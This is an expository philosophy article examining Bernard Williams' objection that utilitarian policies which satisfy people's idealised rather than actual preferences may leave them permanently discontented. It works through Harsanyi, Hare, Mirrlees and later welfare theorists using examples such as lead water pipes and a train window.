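# Bernard Williams' Objection to Policies Built on Idealised Preferences

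## Why theories of welfare correct people's preferences

Many philosophers and economists think that a person's life goes well when they get what they want, and that governments should choose their policies accordingly. Because people often want things by mistake, most of these thinkers count only the wants people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned clearly. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), an English moral philosopher, objected that people may never come to have those wants, and may stay discontented with a policy that aims to satisfy them. He argued this with the economist Amartya Sen in 1982 and alone in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

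A person's actual preferences are the ones they have now, mistaken or not. Their idealised preferences are the ones they would have under better conditions, such as fuller information and clearer reasoning. Correcting a preference means replacing the actual one with the idealised one when deciding what to do for that person.

### Welfare as getting what one wants

A theory of welfare explains what makes a person's life go well for that person. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, sorts such theories into three families. Mental-state theorists explain welfare in terms of experiences such as pleasure or happiness. Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods, such as health and friendship, benefit people whether or not they want them. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's welfare consists in having their preferences satisfied.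 On a more cautious view, preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, and are good evidence only where people seek their own benefit and judge it well.

Satisfaction here means object satisfaction, which occurs when what a person prefers comes about, whether or not they know it or feel anything. People often also have felt satisfaction, the contentment they feel when they get what they want or believe they have, but on the standard theory welfare does not depend on that feeling.

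The theory appeals partly because it respects people's own judgement. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, illustrate this with Popeye, who likes spinach, and Mary, who does not and has no other use for it. Other things being equal, giving spinach to Popeye makes the world a little better, and giving it to Mary does not. A morality that required Mary to have spinach regardless would be dictatorial. The theory also appeals to those who think we cannot benefit people by giving them things they don't care about and never will. Economists had a further reason, which Heathwood recounts in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. A. C. Pigou and other early welfare economists thought welfare consisted in states of consciousness. They used what people would pay to measure their desires and, indirectly, their welfare. Later economists stopped appealing to states of consciousness and relied on desires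 alone.

Utilitarians turn a theory of welfare into a guide to action. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, break utilitarianism into three claims. Welfarism is the claim that the value of a state of affairs depends only on the welfare of the people in it. Sum-ranking is the claim that one finds that value by adding the individual amounts together. Consequentialism is the claim that the right action, law or institution is the one with the best resulting state of affairs. If U₁ is the first person's utility, U₂ the second's, and so on for n people, the utilitarian chooses whatever makes

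W = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

as large as possible.

James Mirrlees, an economist who contributed to the same volume, gives a policy problem of this form. Workers each decide how much to work based on their wage after tax. The government compares the systems of taxes and subsidies that the economy can afford and picks the one with the greatest total utility. The government's choice therefore depends on how it measures each worker's utility. If workers misjudge what is good for them and the government accepts their judgements, their mistakes affect the total and therefore the tax rates.

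The same problem affects the measurement of utility. John Harsanyi, another economist and the volume's most explicit defender of preference utilitarianism, estimates the strength of preferences from the risks people will take. Suppose a man pays $5 for a ticket with one chance in 1,000 of winning $1,000. Harsanyi infers that winning matters to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5. This assumes the man knows the odds. If he believes he has one chance in ten, the purchase shows only that winning matters ten times as much, and an observer who overlooks his false belief will overestimate how much he wants to win.

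### A want that rests on a false belief

*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) uses an example from Thomas Carson in which a thirsty person wants to drink from a river, unaware that the water is polluted and will make them ill. If welfare is the satisfaction of actual preferences, drinking appears to be good for this person, but it plainly is not. The usual diagnosis is that the desire depends on ignorance, since the person would no longer want to drink if they knew about the pollution.

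Critics of actual preferences have found other defects besides ignorance. Fumagalli's survey includes preferences that shift with how the options are described, preferences that do not form a consistent ranking, and preferences that people have adapted to bad circumstances. In another of Heathwood's cases, a patient needs a tooth drilled and knows that going to the dentist is in his long-term interest, but still does not want to go. He would need a steadier will rather than more facts.

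Correcting preferences has become the standard response to such cases, but Heathwood rejects it. On his theory, each satisfied desire adds to welfare in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated desire subtracts in the same way. If, for illustration, the wish to quench the thirst in the river case has strength 5, and the illness would frustrate other wishes, such as wishes to feel well and to go out the next day, with a combined strength of 20, then drinking scores 5 − 20 = −15 and going thirsty scores −5 + 20 = 15. Drinking is therefore bad for the person all things considered, and the calculation uses only wants that the person has or will have. Heathwood accepts that quenching the thirst is good in itself, and finds nothing odd in this. If the person's life ended a few minutes later, before the illness began, the drink would have made it slightly better.

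This is a good answer to the river case, and unlike correction it does not depend on guessing what people would stop wanting if they knew more. A fully informed person may still be thirsty. The answer works because the harm frustrates other desires of the same person, so it helps less when the problem is a missing desire. Sen and Williams mention people under a severely oppressive regime who lack the courage to desire freedom, or who do not think of desiring it because of their experience or social conditioning. If such people never come to want freedom, the sum will never include a frustrated desire for it. Heathwood accepts roughly this kind of verdict. In his view, a buyer who wants a gadget only because of late-night advertising, and who remains pleased with it, is better off. Those who find that too permissive have to count something besides people's actual desires, and many of them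 have turned to the desires people would have.

### Harsanyi, Hare and Mirrlees

Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy holds that, in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". This seems to rule out correcting those preferences. Yet he also thinks it absurd that we should have the same obligation to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. A hedonist can distinguish them by whether they lead to pleasure. Harsanyi has no such outside standard, so he looks for a standard within the person's own preferences.

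Harsanyi's solution is to distinguish manifest from true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are the actual preferences their behaviour reveals, including any that stem from factual errors, careless reasoning, or strong emotions that temporarily hinder rational choice. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, thought about them as carefully as possible, and were in the best frame of mind for choosing rationally. Each condition corrects one of the defects, so the definition covers the frightened dental patient as well as the ignorant drinker. Harsanyi concludes that social utility must be a function of true preferences.

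It is less clear than Harsanyi suggests that this respects preference autonomy. He says that when people want something bad for them, their preferences "at some deeper level" conflict with what they are trying to achieve. That describes a preference the person already has, beneath the mistaken one. His formal definition requires only that the person *would* have the preference under conditions that may never come about. The drinker probably does have a standing wish to stay well, but it does not follow that every true preference has such a counterpart in the person's present psychology.

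Harsanyi also excludes from social utility all "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He does so on moral grounds, not because these preferences rest on error. A sadist may know every relevant fact and reason correctly, in which case the wish to hurt someone is a true preference by Harsanyi's definition. But Harsanyi thinks our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, and no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help that person hurt another. He still counts the sadist as a member of the moral community, but gives the hostile part of the sadist's personality no weight in social utility.

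R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who had taught Williams as an undergraduate, arrived at corrected preferences by a different argument. On Hare's account, making a moral judgement means prescribing for everyone in situations of a given kind, whichever position one might occupy in them. I must therefore ask what I would wish for myself in each affected person's position, with that person's likings in place of mine, and give all of these wishes equal weight. Hare adds that I must do this rationally, and so must consider what others would desire if they were "perfectly prudent", that is, if they desired what they would desire "if they were fully informed and unconfused". For one paragraph he marks every such word with a subscript, writing "desire_p" for a prudent desire. He then drops the subscript as too cumbersome and asks readers to supply it from there on, so almost every later mention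 of desire in his essay refers to idealised desire.

Hare, unlike Harsanyi, counts malicious desires. He weighs the sadist's desire by its intensity, but argues that it is outweighed in practice because the victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, sadists can often find substitutes or even a cure, and the side effects of indulging them are enormous.

Hare later became less committed to correcting preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* quotes him as leaning, in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981), towards a full account that "would assign weight to all preferences", and explains why his own method might lead him there. If moral thinking requires me to identify with other people as they are, I seem bound to take on their uninformed preferences along with the rest. The same entry offers a possible repair, which is that people may have a higher-level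 preference that others discount whatever they want only out of ignorance. Correction would then rest on something people actually want, but it would apply only where they want it, and most people also want to act on their own judgement in some parts of their lives.

Mirrlees comes closest to the situation that troubled Williams. He wants utility to describe people's well-being, as distinct from their conception of it, and he allows that people's convictions about their own good can be "unshakable" and still mistaken. For example, someone may be unable to give up the conventional view that more money always makes them better off, despite good evidence that beyond a certain point it leads similar people into alcoholism and excessive self-concern, which this person would dislike if they understood them. Mirrlees argues that such evidence should alter the utility function the economist assigns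 to the person, because "with full understanding" the person "would come to accept the rightness of the altered utility function".

He limits the proposal in two ways. The alteration must have an empirical basis, so an economist may not simply prefer other tastes to the person's own. The proposal also applies only to evaluating outcomes, so there may still be good arguments for procedures that respect what people say they want. But the acceptance he relies on is hypothetical, and he has already conceded that the actual conviction may not change.

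In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered identifying a person's good with what they would desire if they could foresee perfectly, both intellectually and emotionally, what attaining it would be like. In Heathwood's reading, he did not finally adopt this view. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), held that a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. Richard Brandt asked which preferences would survive vivid and repeated attention to well-confirmed facts, an exercise he called cognitive psychotherapy.

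### Degrees of correction

The phrases "relevant information", "fully informed" and "full understanding" leave open how much a person has to know. Fumagalli's classification shows the range of possible requirements. Theories of actual preference count the preferences people have when they choose. Theories of informed preference count those that people can form from accurate information and considered judgement about their options and circumstances. Theories of ideal preference count those that people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, a formula Fumagalli takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the behavioural economist Richard Thaler. He places Harsanyi's true preferences in the ideal group.

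Both informed and ideal theorists require preferences to meet conditions of information and consistency. Consistency requires, for example, that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefer tea to water. Ideal theorists require both conditions to be met in full. Informed theorists require less, and Fumagalli allows that incompletely informed and partly inconsistent preferences may still constitute welfare. How much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice. A single sentence about the water is enough at the river, but a choice of career would require much more, and there is no clear point at which a preference becomes informed.

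Fumagalli defines an informed preference as one that people are able to form, whereas an ideal preference may be out of reach for any human being, since nobody has complete information or unlimited powers of thought. He defends the informed version and regards the ideal one as untenable, partly because a fully informed counterpart might be so unlike the actual person that its wishes would have little to do with that person's good. Other theorists have tried to solve this problem by asking what the fully informed self would want for the uninformed one.

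### Filter and replacement

A theory that corrects preferences has to specify how much to correct them and what to do with a preference that fails the test. One option is to filter out mistaken preferences and count only the actual preferences that remain. The other is to replace a mistaken preference with what the person would want instead, even if the person does not want it now.

A theorist of actual preference counts all of a person's actual preferences. A filter counts only those that are also among the person's idealised preferences. Replacement counts all the idealised preferences, including any the person does not have. Suppose the thirsty walker wants to drink straight away, stay well and go climbing tomorrow, but would want to boil the water first if they knew it was polluted. A filter drops the wish to drink straight away and keeps the other two. Replacement does the same and adds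 the wish to boil the water.

Harsanyi uses both replacement and filtering. He writes that irrational preferences must give way to true ones, which is replacement, and he excludes antisocial preferences without putting anything in their place, which is filtering. Hare's prudent desires and Mirrlees' altered utility function are replacements. Filtering is more modest, but it has a technical problem. Utility numbers come from a consistent ranking of all the options, and, as Sen and Williams point out against Harsanyi, a ranking may no longer be consistent once some of its motives are removed. Filtering also can't help people who have never come to want something, such as the subjects of the oppressive regime, whereas replacement can credit them with a desire for freedom.

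Replacing preferences can lead a policymaker to serve one that nobody holds, whereas filtering them never does. Under either method, people may be unhappy with the result. If a warden fences off the polluted river, this satisfies the walker's wish to stay well, but a walker who does not believe in the pollution still wants to drink and cannot. If the warden instead insists on boiling the water, the walker has to wait for something they never asked for. Usually the warden explains and the walker believes it, which ends the disagreement, but Williams' objection concerns the cases in which that does not happen.

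## What Williams argued in 1982 and 1985

Williams stated the objection twice, each time in about a sentence within a longer criticism of utilitarianism. He first made it with Sen in their introduction to *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), while discussing the contributions of Hare, Harsanyi and Mirrlees. They complained that utilitarianism loses much of its intuitive appeal when it corrects preferences. Williams made the objection again in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), in a chapter that deals at length with Hare, where he asked when a utilitarian has any reason to correct preferences.

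### Reduction and idealisation

Sen and Williams say the most basic attraction of utilitarianism is the thought that it must be sensible to bring about what people want. But utilitarians process people's wants in two ways before counting them. The first, reduction, is to treat interests, ideals, aspirations and desires alike as preferences that differ only in strength. A woman's liking for cheese and her conviction that it is wrong to keep cows would both be counted, and the conviction would count for more only if it were stronger. The second, which Sen and Williams call idealisation, is to correct people's preferences. In their view, every utilitarian theory involves reduction, but theorists differ in how far they idealise.

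They object to reduction partly because people do not treat all their own motives alike. Anyone sane can set aside a mere liking when there is reason to. Criticising one's own ideals is more puzzling, since ideals are among the standards people use to judge their other wants.

Sen and Williams object to idealisation because people may not have the preferences Harsanyi calls true. If people never come to want what it would be rational for them to want, they may always be "actually unsatisfied" by the results of the correct policy, either because they do not get what they want or because they feel displeased. Sen and Williams call this "a large step from what was promised" in the appeal to what people want. They apply the objection to mild as well as drastic correction, so a theorist cannot escape it by requiring a little information instead of omniscience. Someone who lacks a single fact and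 refuses to believe it may never form the corrected preference.

A defender of correction can reply that correcting people's preferences often still serves something they already want. The thirsty walker wants to drink to feel better, and the polluted water won't help, so keeping the walker away from it serves that want. This reply works well when people are mistaken about the means to their ends. It works less well for the oppressive regime, whose subjects may have no present want that freedom would serve.

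Sen and Williams also find "a conflict in spirit" between the two steps. Reduction comes from a hard-headed wish to take the world, and the wants in it, as they are, whereas idealisation begins to adjust those wants towards what they might better be. The two steps are still logically consistent, since a theorist can correct everyone's preferences first and then compare them on one scale. Not everyone who favours reduction does so out of hard-headedness, either. Hare's reason is that an ideal is a kind of desire, in a broad sense for which he borrows Aristotle's word *orexis*. But the objection does count against anyone who recommends utilitarianism because it takes people as they are, since that reason cannot support a policy of overriding their wants.

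Reduction turns moral convictions into preferences, and idealisation removes preferences that depend on confused thinking, so together the two steps expose far more to correction than either would alone. Sen and Williams say that most utilitarians regard non-utilitarian outlooks as confused, and on that view no preference that comes from such an outlook would count. In 1985 Williams adds that he suspects Harsanyi's ban on antisocial preferences is really aimed at anti-utilitarian ones.

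Hare does not go this far, and he expressly gives other people's ideals impartial consideration. But he also believes that utilitarianism follows from the meaning of moral words, so it is hard for him to explain why rejecting it is not a mistake that should be corrected. Suppose a villager wants an old burial ground left alone because she thinks the living owe this to the dead. If an official treats her conviction as confusion and builds on the site, she is unlikely to change her mind, because she does not think she is mistaken and no further facts about the site will persuade her. A theorist can avoid this result by correcting only mistakes of fact and logic, and by not counting moral disagreement as either.

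The introduction refers readers to Frederic Schick's chapter in the same volume for how to allow for the gap between actual and true preferences, but Schick addresses a different question. He argues that people value events only under some description, and asks which description a utilitarian should use. For example, you may care a great deal about winning the lottery but not at all about whether the last ticket sold is drawn, because you do not know that you hold that ticket. Schick does not discuss people who remain discontented. His example does show that what a person actually wants can be unclear when she lacks information, even before anyone has tried to correct her preferences.

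### The World Agent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams disliked Hare's approach to philosophy all his life, but he thought Hare's theory, which Hare developed further in *Moral Thinking*, made a basic motive of utilitarianism exceptionally clear. The theory also shows why correcting people's preferences can seem so natural.

On Hare's theory, someone who asks what ought to happen must imagine being each person affected. Hare holds that one cannot know what another person prefers, and what having that preference is like, without acquiring a matching preference of the same strength about what should happen if one were in that person's position. Suppose Clara must decide whether a train window should be open or shut. Ann wants it open with strength 3, and Ben wants it shut with strength 5. After imagining herself in both positions, Clara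 has a preference of strength 3 for opening the window if she were Ann, and one of strength 5 for shutting it if she were Ben. She is not allowed to favour either on moral grounds, because the exercise is meant to test all moral grounds. She can only compare strengths, so she decides that the window should be shut, as a utilitarian would. Someone who did this for everybody would hold all the world's preferences at once, and Williams calls this imaginary figure the World Agent.

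Now suppose that Ben wants the window shut only because he thinks there is smoke outside, and Clara knows there is none. Once she takes on Ben's preference, she has a preference that she knows rests on a mistake, and sensible people drop such preferences. Hare requires her to drop it, because she must make the preferences she has collected prudent before she compares them. That leaves only Ann's preference, so the window should be open. This reasoning makes sense for one person deliberating about her own wants, and the model treats all the wants as Clara's own, but Ben still believes there is smoke outside and is sitting by an open window.

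Williams therefore argues that correction suits the World Agent only if we take the model literally, and that the model then looks bizarre. An agent with so many conflicting projects would be "in bad shape". She would need values of her own to decide between them. If she drew these values from the preferences she had collected, she would again have too many, because people's values conflict as well. Williams thinks that such a collection is intelligible only as the preferences of different people. He quotes the philosopher John Findlay, who called the separateness of persons "the basic fact for morals".

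An ideal observer need not merge everyone into one agent. Roderick Firth, an American philosopher, imagined an observer who knows everything and surveys people's preferences without taking them on. Ben's mistake never becomes this observer's own, so ordinary prudence gives the observer no reason to correct it. Williams points out that impartiality alone gives the observer no reason to do anything, and that he might as well frustrate as many preferences as possible. He needs some benevolence. If he wants people to get what they want, he has a reason to shut the window for Ben, but if he wants them to do well, he needs to know when correcting their preferences benefits them.

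### The utilitarian administration

Williams thinks correction becomes less appropriate outside the World Agent model. To justify it, a utilitarian would need to show that acting on the uncorrected preference would give the agent and others less utility than acting on a corrected one. Misinformation alone is never enough. A man who enjoys sitting on a certain bench because he wrongly thinks Keats wrote there may lose nothing by his mistake, in which case a utilitarian has no reason to move him to the right bench. A man who wrongly thinks he drives well after drinking endangers others as well as himself, and their losses count too.

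Williams then gives his political example. A utilitarian administration acts on what people would prefer if they were better informed. These people may never correct their errors. If they don't, they will never have the preferences the administration is trying to satisfy, and they may always be discontented with what it does.

He adds no details, but it is easy to supply a case. Suppose the residents of a town think that their lead water pipes are harmless, and want the council to spend its money on a swimming pool. If they knew what lead does to children, they would want new pipes. The council replaces the pipes, and many residents never accept the evidence. The argument has seven steps:

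1. The administration chooses policies to satisfy people's idealised preferences.
2. Some people's actual preferences rest on errors that they may never lose.
3. While they keep these errors, they do not have the idealised preferences.
4. So the administration may be trying to satisfy preferences that these people will never have.
5. So these people may always be discontented with its policies.
6. A utilitarian must count their discontent as a loss.
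7. So a utilitarian cannot justify correcting a preference merely by showing that it rests on error.

The first five steps make up the example, and Williams asserts the seventh just before he gives the example. He does not state the sixth, but without it the example would not support the seventh.

The first step describes how the council decides, and does not require it to hide anything. Sen and Williams criticise what they call Government House utilitarianism, in which a utilitarian elite controls a society whose majority may not share its beliefs. Though the council may look like a small case of this, it could publish all its evidence and hold a meeting every week, and some residents might still not believe it.

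The second step is only that errors may persist, and the 1982 introduction adds a complication that the later example leaves out. Utilitarians tend to treat people's preferences as given independently of how a utilitarian society would run, a habit that Sen and Williams call abstraction. In practice, finding out what people would prefer requires institutions that themselves form and change preferences. A council that wants to know what residents would choose if they understood lead poisoning may have to explain it to them, and some will then change their minds. But the council could explain it to only two hundred residents, see what they choose, and assume that the others would choose the same, which would leave most of the town with its errors.

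The third step has exceptions. A resident who thinks lead is harmless may still want new pipes because the old ones give the water a metallic taste. She then has the idealised preference despite her error. Williams writes as if keeping the error always rules out the preference, but it does so only for people who have no other reason for that preference.

The fifth step also does not follow from the fourth without further assumptions. People can have no wish for a policy and still not mind it. Some residents may hardly notice the new pipes, and others may come to like the water. To be discontented, they must want something the policy denies them, such as the pool, and notice that they do not have it. Both conditions are fairly common in politics, but Williams derives the discontent from the missing preference alone. He uses "always" to say that the people affected may never become content,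 not to predict that every such policy will leave everyone discontented.

Utilitarians are most likely to dispute the sixth step. Those who count pleasure and displeasure have to count the years of resentment, and those who count actual preferences have to count the frustrated wish for a pool. But a utilitarian who counts only idealised preferences can deny that frustrating this wish is a loss, because informed residents would not want a pool. For this utilitarian, the resentment matters only if informed residents would want to avoid it.

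The best reason for resisting that answer is in the 1982 text. If utilitarians defend their view by saying that it is sensible to bring about what people want, they abandon that defence when they give the residents' actual wants no weight. This reason does not apply to anyone who supports idealised preferences on other grounds, such as Harsanyi's claim that we cannot have the same obligation to satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. To succeed against such a theorist, the objection needs a separate argument that frustrating a mistaken preference makes someone worse off.

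The seventh step follows from the sixth and is modest. The council may still be right to replace the pipes, because the children's health may matter far more than the residents' annoyance. It has no general duty to do whatever people ask. But it has to weigh their annoyance, even though they are wrong about lead.

Williams' test allows correction when it produces more utility, but in this passage he does not say how to measure utility. If the council measures it by idealised preferences, the corrected policy passes automatically, because satisfying those preferences is its whole purpose. The test rules anything out only if utility also includes something else, such as how people feel or whether they get what they actually want over the years. Williams also thinks correction is appropriate when the concern is with people's interests, about which they can be mistaken, though he then asks what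 right anyone has to act on it.

### From sympathy to paternalism

Williams also objects to the exercise of imagination from which Hare's theory begins. Hare takes the question "How would it be for me if I were in his position?" to mean "How would it be for him?", which leaves nothing of the original person. Williams illustrates this with an old joke. Someone says that if he had been Roosevelt, he would not have made all those concessions to Stalin, and is told that if he had been Roosevelt, he would have done whatever Roosevelt did.

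If identification is that complete, Clara must imagine believing in the smoke when she imagines being Ben. The preference she acquires will be as mistaken as his, and it ought to stay mistaken if identification is the aim. Yet Hare's procedure ends with her improving it. Williams takes this as typical of "all utilitarian politics", in which benevolence "gets credentials from sympathy and passes them on to paternalism". Paternalism is acting for someone's good in a way that overrides or bypasses their own judgement. Clara claims to decide fairly for Ben because she has seen things exactly as he does, but she opens the window because she doesn't share his belief in the smoke.

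Hare might answer that Clara should first find out what Ben wants and then apply what she knows, but in the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he makes the correction part of identifying with Ben. Clara is to do for Ben what she would prudently wish done for her if she had Ben's *prudent* desires. She need never imagine wanting what Ben actually wants, so she identifies with a better-informed Ben rather than the uninformed Ben on the train.

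A more promising defence is that we can care about people who are mistaken without wanting what they want. We even do this for ourselves, as someone on the way to a party may give a friend the car keys, knowing that by midnight he will want them back. Ingmar Persson made a related point against Hare, which Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) discusses in *Logic, Facts and Representation*. Hare thought that prudent people should not put what they now want for a later time ahead of what they will want when that time comes. Persson replied that this would be *imprudent* if they expected the later preference to rest on confused or incomplete thinking. In the same way, Clara can sympathise with Ben, reflect that she would hate to sit in a stuffy carriage because of an imaginary danger, and want the window open for his sake.

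Hare cannot easily use this defence, because his argument from imagination to utilitarianism fails if Clara can know what Ben prefers, and how strongly, without acquiring a matching preference. Williams argues that people can understand a preference without sharing it. He knows that if his house caught fire, he would want, with the greatest possible intensity, to get out. He takes precautions now, but his present wish is much weaker, and it would be irrational for it to be as strong, partly because a fire is improbable. A cruel person, too, may understand a victim's suffering much as a sympathetic person does and have no wish to relieve it.

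Williams is right that total identification with a person should preserve that person's mistakes, but ordinary sympathy can coexist with correcting them. His phrase "all utilitarian politics" is also too broad, because a government that added up people's actual preferences without correcting them would not move from sympathy to paternalism in this way. Williams concedes at the end of his discussion that other versions of utilitarianism escape some of his criticisms.

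### What Hare said to his critics

Hare answered his critics in *Hare and Critics* (1988), a collection of essays on *Moral Thinking* with his comments. Williams contributed the chapter "The Structure of Hare's Theory". *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994) cites both the chapter and Hare's comments, but on a different dispute, over whether everyday moral thinking and utilitarian reflection can coexist in one person.

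Hare's comments in reply to Richard Brandt come closest to the present objection. Brandt had pointed out that Hare's argument requires us to form a preference that matches the other person's ideal preference, not their actual one. Hare said he lacked the space to deal with this fully, but he answered briefly, in a passage Rønnow-Rasmussen quotes, that utilitarians seek to maximise a person's utility over time. He therefore excludes a present preference as imprudent if satisfying it would frustrate a greater future one.

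This justifies keeping the walker from the polluted river, because tomorrow the walker will actually want to be well. The council can use it too, since residents want their children to do well at school even if they never connect this with the pipes. But the answer compares preferences that people have at different times, much as Heathwood's does. It meets the condition Williams had already accepted, that correction should produce more utility, but it gives no reason to satisfy a preference the person will never have.

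Hare also told Brandt that the preferences to consider are those that survive cognitive psychotherapy, Brandt's exercise of repeated attention to the facts. Some of these may be bizarre, but Hare would give them equal weight because, "however bizarre, they are important to the people who have them". This is a good reason to count bizarre preferences and an equally good reason to count mistaken ones, which also matter to the people who have them, but it doesn't support counting preferences that nobody has.

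The philosopher Peter Sandøe thought that Hare had missed Brandt's point. He asked how Hare could avoid giving people what they would prefer if they were rational, even where their irrationality makes this pointless or damaging. His example is people who refuse to give blood for fear of getting AIDS. They would stop refusing for that reason if they knew the conditions under which Danes give blood, but he thought some of them would never learn the facts or draw the right conclusions. Treating them as willing donors would satisfy a preference they do not have, and would probably terrify them. Sandøe's example is very close to Williams' case, and Rønnow-Rasmussen refers readers to the 1982 introduction when discussing it.

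Rønnow-Rasmussen is inclined to agree with Sandøe about at least some cases. He finds that Hare's remarks on irrational preferences do not settle what Hare would say about Sandøe's example, since none of the remarks he quotes deals with people who stay discontented. Because nobody knows everything, he also suggests an easier standard of correction, under which we might count only those preferences that we have reason to think would survive if the person made full use of our own well-supported beliefs. This is more practical than asking what someone would want with full information. It does not help with Sandøe's example, though, because the fear of giving blood fails this standard too, and the frightened people still have it.

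Hare did recognise that an attitude can outlast the evidence against it. In *Moral Thinking* he appears to consider a doctor who sees from the facts that he ought to give up a preference but cannot. Hare suggests that by going against his conviction, even if doing so causes great suffering, the doctor may make it easier for himself and others to overcome it later, until people generally abandon it. That would justify the suffering only if the attitude eventually weakened, but the people in Williams' example may never give up their errors.

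## Can satisfying a preference nobody holds benefit anyone?

The council in the lead-pipe example spends its money on a preference that many residents will never have. Williams objects that these residents may always be discontented. The council could reply that it never promised contentment, since on the standard theory of welfare people can get what they want without feeling anything. That would be a good reply if the residents lacked only the feeling, but they also lack the preference, and it is hard to see how they benefit when the council satisfies a want they do not have.

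### Frustration, discontent and the missing preference

When Sen and Williams say that a corrected policy may leave people "actually unsatisfied", they could be making any of three complaints. The council may deny a resident something she wants, such as the pool. She may feel discontented. Or satisfying her idealised preference may not benefit her, because only a better-informed version of her would have that preference.

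These complaints often go together, but each can arise alone. Suppose the council cancels the pool while its website shows the building work going ahead. A resident who trusts the website has lost what she wanted but feels content. If the council builds the pool and she hears a false rumour that it has not, she feels discontented although she has what she wanted. Her neighbour, who never cared about pools or pipes, loses nothing he wanted and feels no discontent, but he too lacks the preference the council is trying to satisfy.

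We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much depends on which complaint we accept. Suppose the resident would, if informed, want new pipes with strength 9. A council that counts only idealised preferences enters +9 for her. She actually wants the pool with strength 4, and her annoyance counts as −2 on the same scale.

| Complaint | Change to her entry | What the critic must assume |
|---|---|---|
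| Frustration | Subtract 4 | Mistaken preferences still count |
| Discontent | Subtract 2 | Feelings count |
| Missing preference | Replace 9 with 0 | A preference benefits only someone who has it |

If we accept only the complaints about frustration and discontent, her total is 9 − 4 − 2 = 3, and she still gains from the pipes. If we accept all three, her total is 0 − 4 − 2 = −6. These figures leave out her children and everyone else in town, so the council might be right to go ahead in either case, but with −6 it could no longer claim to be acting for her sake.

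The frustration complaint applies to filtering as well as replacement, since a council that only filtered out mistaken preferences would also ignore her wish for the pool. The discontent complaint applies to every unpopular policy, including those based on actual preferences, because somebody usually loses a vote. A council could even meet this complaint by hiding what it had done. Theorists of almost every kind can agree to weigh discontent against a policy's benefits. The complaint about the missing preference applies only to replacement. It is that the council has counted a benefit that does not exist, and it does not depend on anyone being harmed.

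### The stranger's recovery

The reply from object satisfaction addresses discontent. If I want my sister's operation to succeed and it does, but the hospital mistakenly tells me it failed, I feel terrible even though I got what I wanted. My misery doesn't show that my preference went unsatisfied.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known case of a desire being satisfied without the person feeling satisfied. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), he imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never hears that the stranger later recovers. If fulfilling any desire benefits the person who has it, this recovery makes Parfit's life go better.

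Parfit finds that implausible and rejects the theory that implies it. His case shows that object satisfaction can occur without any feeling, but it also suggests that object satisfaction alone is not always a benefit, so it helps the council less than it might seem to. Heathwood, who defends actual desires against the charge that many of them are mistaken, says his own simple theory is probably false because of cases like this.

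We can deny that Parfit benefits without making welfare depend on feelings. He describes a Success Theory, which counts only people's preferences about their own lives. If he strongly wants other people not to deceive him, then on this theory it is bad for him if they do, even if he never finds out. He also imagines himself as an exile who tried to bring up his children well and can never learn what became of them. If their lives go badly, partly because of his mistakes as a parent, the theory implies that his own life has gone worse. But if an avalanche kills one of them, his own life has not gone worse, because his wish that they live happily is about their lives.

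Other theorists exclude the stranger for different reasons. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that people want things for someone's sake. I can want my child to win an award for the child's sake or for my own. Parfit presumably wanted the recovery for the stranger's sake, which would explain why it does not benefit Parfit. Griffin (1998), in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, considers our wish that people in the twenty-fifth century should flourish. He agrees that its fulfilment cannot improve our lives now, but his reason is that it does not fall under any of the goods that enhance a life, such as happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and personal relations.

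So the reply from object satisfaction holds for at least some preferences, and people's discontent doesn't by itself prove that they have lost anything. But in all these examples somebody has the preference. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover, and the exile wanted to be a good parent. Suppose instead that a father never cared how he brought up his children, though he would have cared if he had understood how much they needed from him. They do well, partly because of habits he happened to teach them. Parfit thinks the exile is worse off because he failed at being a good parent, which was among the things he cared about most. We cannot say that the indifferent father succeeded at something he cared about. Cases of unfelt satisfaction give us reason to think that people can benefit without feeling it, but not that they can benefit from the satisfaction of a preference they never had.

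*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a stricter view, on which people benefit from a desire only when they are aware both that they have what they desire and that they desire it at that time. A false belief does not count as awareness, so the resident who trusts the website gains nothing from her imaginary pool. The pipes do not benefit her by satisfying her idealised preference either, because she cannot be aware of a desire she does not have. Anyone who thinks that undetected deception harms its victims will find this view hard to accept. But even those who reject it have no reason yet to think that satisfying a preference a person does not have can benefit that person.

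### The classical record

In *Hypotetiska preferenser*, the philosopher Dan Egonsson (2006) asks what the point could be of satisfying a purely hypothetical preference, a problem on which he cites Sen and Williams. He imagines that your daughter loves hard rock and badly wants a hard rock record for her birthday. You have reason to think she loves it only because she has not heard enough of anything else. If she gave classical music a chance, it would give her deeper and more intense experiences.

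By Harsanyi's standard, then, her preference for the hard rock record is irrational. The best remedy would be to train her ear until she discovered this for herself, but you know she would never agree to it. The only way left to respect her rational preference seems to be to buy the classical record, which you know she will never listen to.

Egonsson finds it hard to see how this gift could make her life better. He accepts that it can be reasonable to act on a preference she has, if it would survive full information. But she has no preference for classical music, and as far as you know she never will. Filtering raises a similar difficulty. If you refuse to buy the hard rock record because she would not want it if she were fully informed, and buy nothing instead, she has a disappointing birthday and it is not clear what she has gained.

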